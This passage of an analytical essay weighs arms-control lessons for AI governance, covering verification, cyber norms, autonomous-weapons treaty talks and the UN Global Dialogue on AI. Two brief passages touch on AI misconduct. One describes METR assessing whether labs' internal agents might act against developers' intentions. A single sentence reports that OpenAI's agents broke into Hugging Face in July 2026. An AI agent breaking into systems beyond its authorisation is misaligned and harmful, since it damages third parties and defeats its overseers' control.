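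Satellites already present this difficulty. Patton and Podvig point out that a jammer built to disrupt other satellites could look like a powerful communications payload, and that a satellite's function can change after launch, so an inspection on the ground might find nothing wrong. They suggest that owners declare a satellite's purpose and publish its orbital data, so that others can see whether it behaves as described. The equivalent for AI would be to check both what the developer built and what the model does after release. Monitoring a model after release is feasible while it runs on the company's own servers, but mostly not once users can download it.

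### How far the nuclear comparison helps

The best argument for borrowing from arms control is that governments can choose limits based on what inspectors can see. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), suggested rules about the visible features or behaviour of AI-enabled weapons, since inspectors would struggle to examine the software inside. They also saw computing hardware as a possible point of control. Akash Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), listed ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres, including satellite images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, inspections of chip factories and chips that report their own location. A cheat might evade any one of these methods but would find it much harder to evade several together.

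AI could also make inspectors better at their jobs. Shaw and colleagues expect machine learning to help analysts use satellite images to spot changes at sensitive sites. They suggest computer simulations of a facility could help inspectors prepare better questions before a visit.

Sceptics answer that nuclear control relies on a physical bottleneck, which AI may not always have. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without fissile material, which takes large, specialised plants to produce. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). On that comparison, the nuclear model looks useful only while dangerous AI depends on physical resources that governments can control. For now, chips are such a resource, at least for the largest training runs. But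 running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a leaked model file cannot be recalled.

Another objection seems stronger. Shaw and colleagues argue that AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes, and nobody can count or ban those effects directly. One of their examples is software that helps nuclear commanders interpret warnings. Such software could make a war more likely without adding any warheads, and counting chips would not show how much the commanders trusted it.

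So the comparison is fairly good for a limit on very large training runs but poor for limits on how armies use AI or on models already in circulation, and those are a large share of what worries governments.

In July 2026, Shaw and colleagues proposed "anticipatory arms control", which means seeking restraint before a technology is militarised or difficult to restrict. The proposal grew out of an April 2026 conference in Pacific Grove, California, where more than 100 people from governments, universities, national laboratories and AI companies discussed nuclear and biological risks. The organisers later released seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons and that AI-assisted verification must be responsible and ethical. UNIDIR is a partner in a second conference planned for April 2027.

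The timing is sensible because a developer can still change or withhold a model before release. But as Shaw and colleagues describe it, the proposal has no inspection procedure, and its organisers admit they still need to reach people who aren't already convinced. Official diplomacy doesn't look quicker. Negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed all mention of AI from the draft text, and the conference still failed to agree on a final document.

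### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some companies have meanwhile begun to give outsiders access to their internal AI models. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

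METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows how evaluators can handle confidential information. METR read a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages the company had removed from the public version. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions and tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

An evaluator can learn much more from this kind of access than from a satellite image, and it weakens the claim that commercial secrecy rules out serious inspection. It also resembles demonstrative verification, because no treaty required it. But Patton and Podvig wanted evidence that any observer could test, and the public has to trust METR's account of material the public can't see. A rival government would probably want its own inspectors, or at least those of an international body. METR also has no legal right of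 entry and depends on the companies' agreement. Finally, METR assesses risk, whereas an arms inspector checks compliance with a limit, and governments have not yet agreed on a limit for AI.

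## Norms, confidence-building and binding treaties

Governments have to talk before they can agree on limits for inspectors to check, and most of what Dwan said about AI in 2024 concerned those talks. She told CNN that governance has to be global because the minerals for AI hardware come from all over the world, training data crosses borders, and the leading developers work globally. That inference is a bit hasty, since clothing also has a global supply chain and governments regulate it mostly at home. Her point about capacity is stronger. Many governments want their own models and data centres, but few can supply the energy, so most countries will depend on someone else's AI.

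Dwan accepted that political tensions made such conversations difficult, but thought the speed of the technology made them more necessary. She said this was why the Global Digital Compact proposed an annual policy dialogue, which gatherings such as the Doha Forum could contribute to. She described the dialogue's purpose as "collective learning" and did not say that it should produce rules.

Dwan also worried about who would benefit from AI. She said some people in the AI debate expect the technology to solve every problem and others expect it to take control of humanity. She supported international work on the safety of the most advanced models, but wanted equal attention to the risk that AI widens existing divides. A poor country might use AI to modernise its health service in one jump, or might fall further behind because it lacks data and products. Her concern about attention had some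 basis, since a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

Her institute, UNIDIR, had worked on a similar problem in 2018. Dwan told the First Committee that its primers served its mandate to promote "the informed participation of all Member States", according to the United Nations record. Those on AI and autonomous weapons were free to download, and UNIDIR also wrote a handbook to help governments reduce the work of reporting under several conventional arms agreements. The reasoning is that a ministry gains little from an equal seat in a negotiation if nobody there understands the subject. It is unknown whether the primers changed any government's position.

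Dwan told SpaceWatch.Global in 2019 that a single overarching space treaty was unlikely, and in 2024 she described a trend towards non-binding texts on technology. Both remarks are judgements about what governments will accept. Neither implies that norms are better than treaties, and she has never ranked them that way on record. But her proposals do raise the choice between the two. A reluctant government gives up almost nothing by attending a yearly dialogue, and the dialogue could replace rules as easily as lead to them.

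### Norms without a treaty in cyber security

Governments have already tried the non-binding route with another dual-use technology. From 2009 onwards, small groups of national experts met at the UN to work out how states should behave in cyberspace. They worked by consensus, and three of their reports matter most:

- **2010:** the experts agreed that cyber threats were serious and recommended further talks on norms and confidence-building measures.
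- **2013:** they agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do online.
- **2015:** they listed 11 voluntary norms. States should not, for example, damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents.

The next group failed in 2017 because its members could not agree on how the law applied, especially the right of self-defence and the laws of war. Cuba objected that spelling this out would legitimise military operations in cyberspace.

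The dispute reached the First Committee in October 2018, on the same day that Dwan presented the primers. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Delegates Exchange Views on Best Tools for Shielding Cyberspace*, Robert Wood of the United States complained that Russia's draft resolution "diverged significantly from past consensus texts". He defended the expert groups as productive because they were expert-driven, had deadlines and worked by consensus. Egypt's delegate complained of dominance by a handful of states and wanted the norms codified. Indonesia wanted a legal framework that all states would help to write.

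The General Assembly adopted both sides' resolutions that December. Russia's resolution, which passed by 119 votes to 46, set up a working group open to every member state. The American resolution, which passed by 138 votes to 12, set up another small expert group. The Assembly has 193 members, so at least 64 governments must have voted for both. Both groups reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 2015 norms, although the two processes had seemed likely to produce incompatible sets of rules.

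The norms survived a serious diplomatic split and gave governments agreed terms for accusing each other. The open working group later set up a directory of officials other states can contact during a cyber incident, and in July 2025 its members agreed on a permanent forum.

The norms did not stop cyberattacks. In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to follow the new list of norms. That month, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A Russian expert had helped write the norm against damaging critical infrastructure. Nobody inspects compliance, states have no agreed way to establish who carried out an attack, and there is no set penalty for a violation. The norms may have led some governments to hold back, but there is no evidence to show which attacks they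 prevented.

The cyber record suggests that experts from rival governments can agree on general principles for AI within about five years. It gives much less reason to expect those principles to restrain a government that sees an advantage in breaking them.

### Confidence-building measures for AI

Confidence-building measures require less of a government than norms of restraint do. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR discussed them in March 2021, after Dwan had left the institute, at an event of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the CNAS transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), she thought hard regulation at the UN was unlikely in every area of arms control. Some states had even refused to attend a partly online meeting on autonomous weapons during the pandemic.

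She divided the measures into transparency, cooperation and stability. The American military's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons was an example of transparency. Publishing it brought the United States a lot of criticism, which may discourage others from going first. Cooperation could mean common standards for testing military AI. For stability, the panel discussed automated tripwires, which would halt a system before it escalated a conflict by itself.

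Michael Horowitz, a political scientist on the same panel, doubted that formal arms control suited a general-purpose technology, saying "it's not like we had arms control for electricity". He preferred rules of the road, perhaps modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships. An equivalent for drones and uncrewed boats seems feasible, since other navies can observe their behaviour without examining their software.

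The panel's favourite proposal was a public commitment that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Vignard thought a government could make this commitment alone and then press others to follow. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision. The statement was useful and easy to make, and it came from two governments that agree on little else about AI. But it includes no way to verify compliance, and it doesn't cover the software that shapes what a commander sees before deciding.

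These measures are well suited to preventing accidents and misunderstandings, but they do little to address weapons that work as intended, which is why campaigners want binding law.

### The case for binding law on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular arms. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a binding agreement by 2026. They repeated the call in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to machines that target people (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*).

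The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that attackers must be able to predict what a weapon will do to properly distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh the likely harm, as the laws of war require. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon often won't know what it will hit, or when and where. Existing law restricts such weapons but does not settle how much human control is enough.

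The proposed treaty would ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people directly. It would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use for all others. This is narrower than the phrase "ban killer robots" suggests, since a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles would presumably remain legal, within limits. The ICRC adds that clear rules would spare developers expensive redesigns, and it wants common standards across countries.

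The best precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which states agreed before the weapon was widely used. The analogy is imperfect because armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas autonomous weapons can keep working when an enemy jams their communications and can make up for a shortage of soldiers. The ICRC also describes autonomous weapons as already in use and spreading fast, so it may soon be too late to act before they are widespread.

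On 5 September 2026, an expert group finished three years of work on a draft. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the draft's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts, and the final version no longer mentioned design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable and reliable. The ICRC (2026) had already objected in August that the draft contained no ban on systems that target people. Even so, both organisations considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted to start negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members.

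### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Halfway through, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reported still wider support. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a binding agreement, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

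The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November with a compromise. Governments will spend two years developing rules but have not decided whether the rules will be binding. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the meeting, called this a significant achievement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it that but conceded that the glass could be half empty, according to ABC News. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark saw the outcome as merely an agreement to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

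The decision is better than another mandate for general discussion because it gives negotiators a text to write and a date. But any government that would have vetoed a treaty in 2026 can still veto one in 2028. Dwan has no recorded view on the outcome, or on whether these weapons need a treaty.

Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, had warned earlier in the year against treating a treaty as the only possible success. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, he reported that officials in many countries were weighing several options, including political declarations and guidance on existing law. Those who favour small steps think that even non-binding ones influence conduct and make binding law easier to reach later. Others fear that a weak agreement would use up the political energy needed for a strong one. The cyber case gives some support to both views.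 The norms listed in 2015 lasted and led to further institutions, but more than a decade later there is still no treaty on how states may use cyber operations against each other.

Binding treaties also guarantee less than campaigners sometimes imply. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by strength of oversight. Agreements with independent verification rank highest, followed by those under which states only report on themselves, then those that only provide for consultation. Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme while party to the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty without inspections.

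Wan and colleagues suggest leaving the consensus forum, as governments opposed to cluster munitions did in 2007. They committed to a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and admitted civil society groups. In the end 111 states signed the resulting convention. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since, and Lithuania withdrew in 2025. Wan and colleagues still think the convention made using the weapons more damaging to a state's reputation. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could probably be ready within a few years and would stigmatise the worst of them, but the states with the most advanced programmes would probably not join. Vignard raised this problem in 2021, when she asked what would fill the gap for those states if the others went ahead alone.

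### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Governments put Dwan's proposal into practice fairly quickly for civilian AI. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create two bodies that the Global Digital Compact had called for. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a place to discuss it. Both deal only with non-military AI.

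The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The sustainable development institute IISD reported that the scientific panel presented its first report there, warning that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The main product was an 18-page summary that the two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September. It records areas of agreement and remaining gaps but does not commit any government to anything.

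Supporters of the UN forum stress its reach. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN has a combination of universality and political legitimacy that smaller forums lack. It identifies the protection of children as a recurring theme on which governments might cooperate, but concedes that including everyone makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The centre has listed Dwan as a fellow, so it is not wholly impartial.

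The critics at EJIL: Talk!, three legal scholars, read the statements that governments had submitted. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. The scholars also found very little about where governments might deal with AI's risks to peace and security. They thought only one recurring theme, access to the technology, could lead to commitments. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue only partly open because civil society groups face barriers to meaningful participation.

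Dwan had feared that concern about advanced models would draw attention away from the gap between rich and poor countries. At the first Dialogue, the gap received, if anything, more attention than the models. This is unsurprising, since most members have no frontier laboratory and want access to what the laboratories make. It makes the Dialogue a good place to pursue her aim of inclusion but a less promising one for negotiating limits on the most capable systems.

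Her other aim, shared learning, is harder to assess. High attendance indicates interest, but nobody has yet shown that a government changed a policy because of what it heard in Geneva. One session is also too little to judge by, because the cyber experts took five years to get from a call for more talks to a list of norms. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a better test because its chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities.

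### Whether rapid progress needs a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, Dwan's former employer, doubt that better meetings will be enough, because countries' interests conflict. The United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry through an international agreement, and China cannot accept outside access to its model weights. Countries with less capacity fear losing access to technology if they push for strict rules. Rapid progress may therefore be possible only when a disaster makes inaction unacceptable, because a crisis shortens deadlines and makes vetoes harder to sustain.

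Their examples include the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to new international rules for banks, and the 2017 WannaCry attack, which used malicious software to lock computers around the world for ransom. They say WannaCry strengthened national cyber authorities and helped clarify the norms on state conduct. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 is probably the best example. By September, governments had adopted a convention that obliges states to report such accidents promptly. Governments acted this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting in 1985.

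A non-binding text that achieves little in ordinary times can become the first draft of a binding treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise find that governments respond best to a crisis when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They recommend drafting treaty frameworks in advance, agreeing on red lines, giving national AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and setting up back channels between rival governments.

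Their theory is hard to test because it is easy to pick only the crises that produced agreements. They include a counterexample, the disjointed response to COVID-19. It is also unclear how bad an AI crisis would have to be to produce an agreement. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and when the Security Council discussed AI two months later, the major governments still disagreed about what to do.

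Preparing a text before a crisis also requires a forum to draft it. One of the crises that Wilkinson and colleagues describe is the misuse of autonomous weapons. Military AI is outside the Global Dialogue's remit, so a text for that crisis would have to come from the Geneva weapons talks, where a single government can block it.
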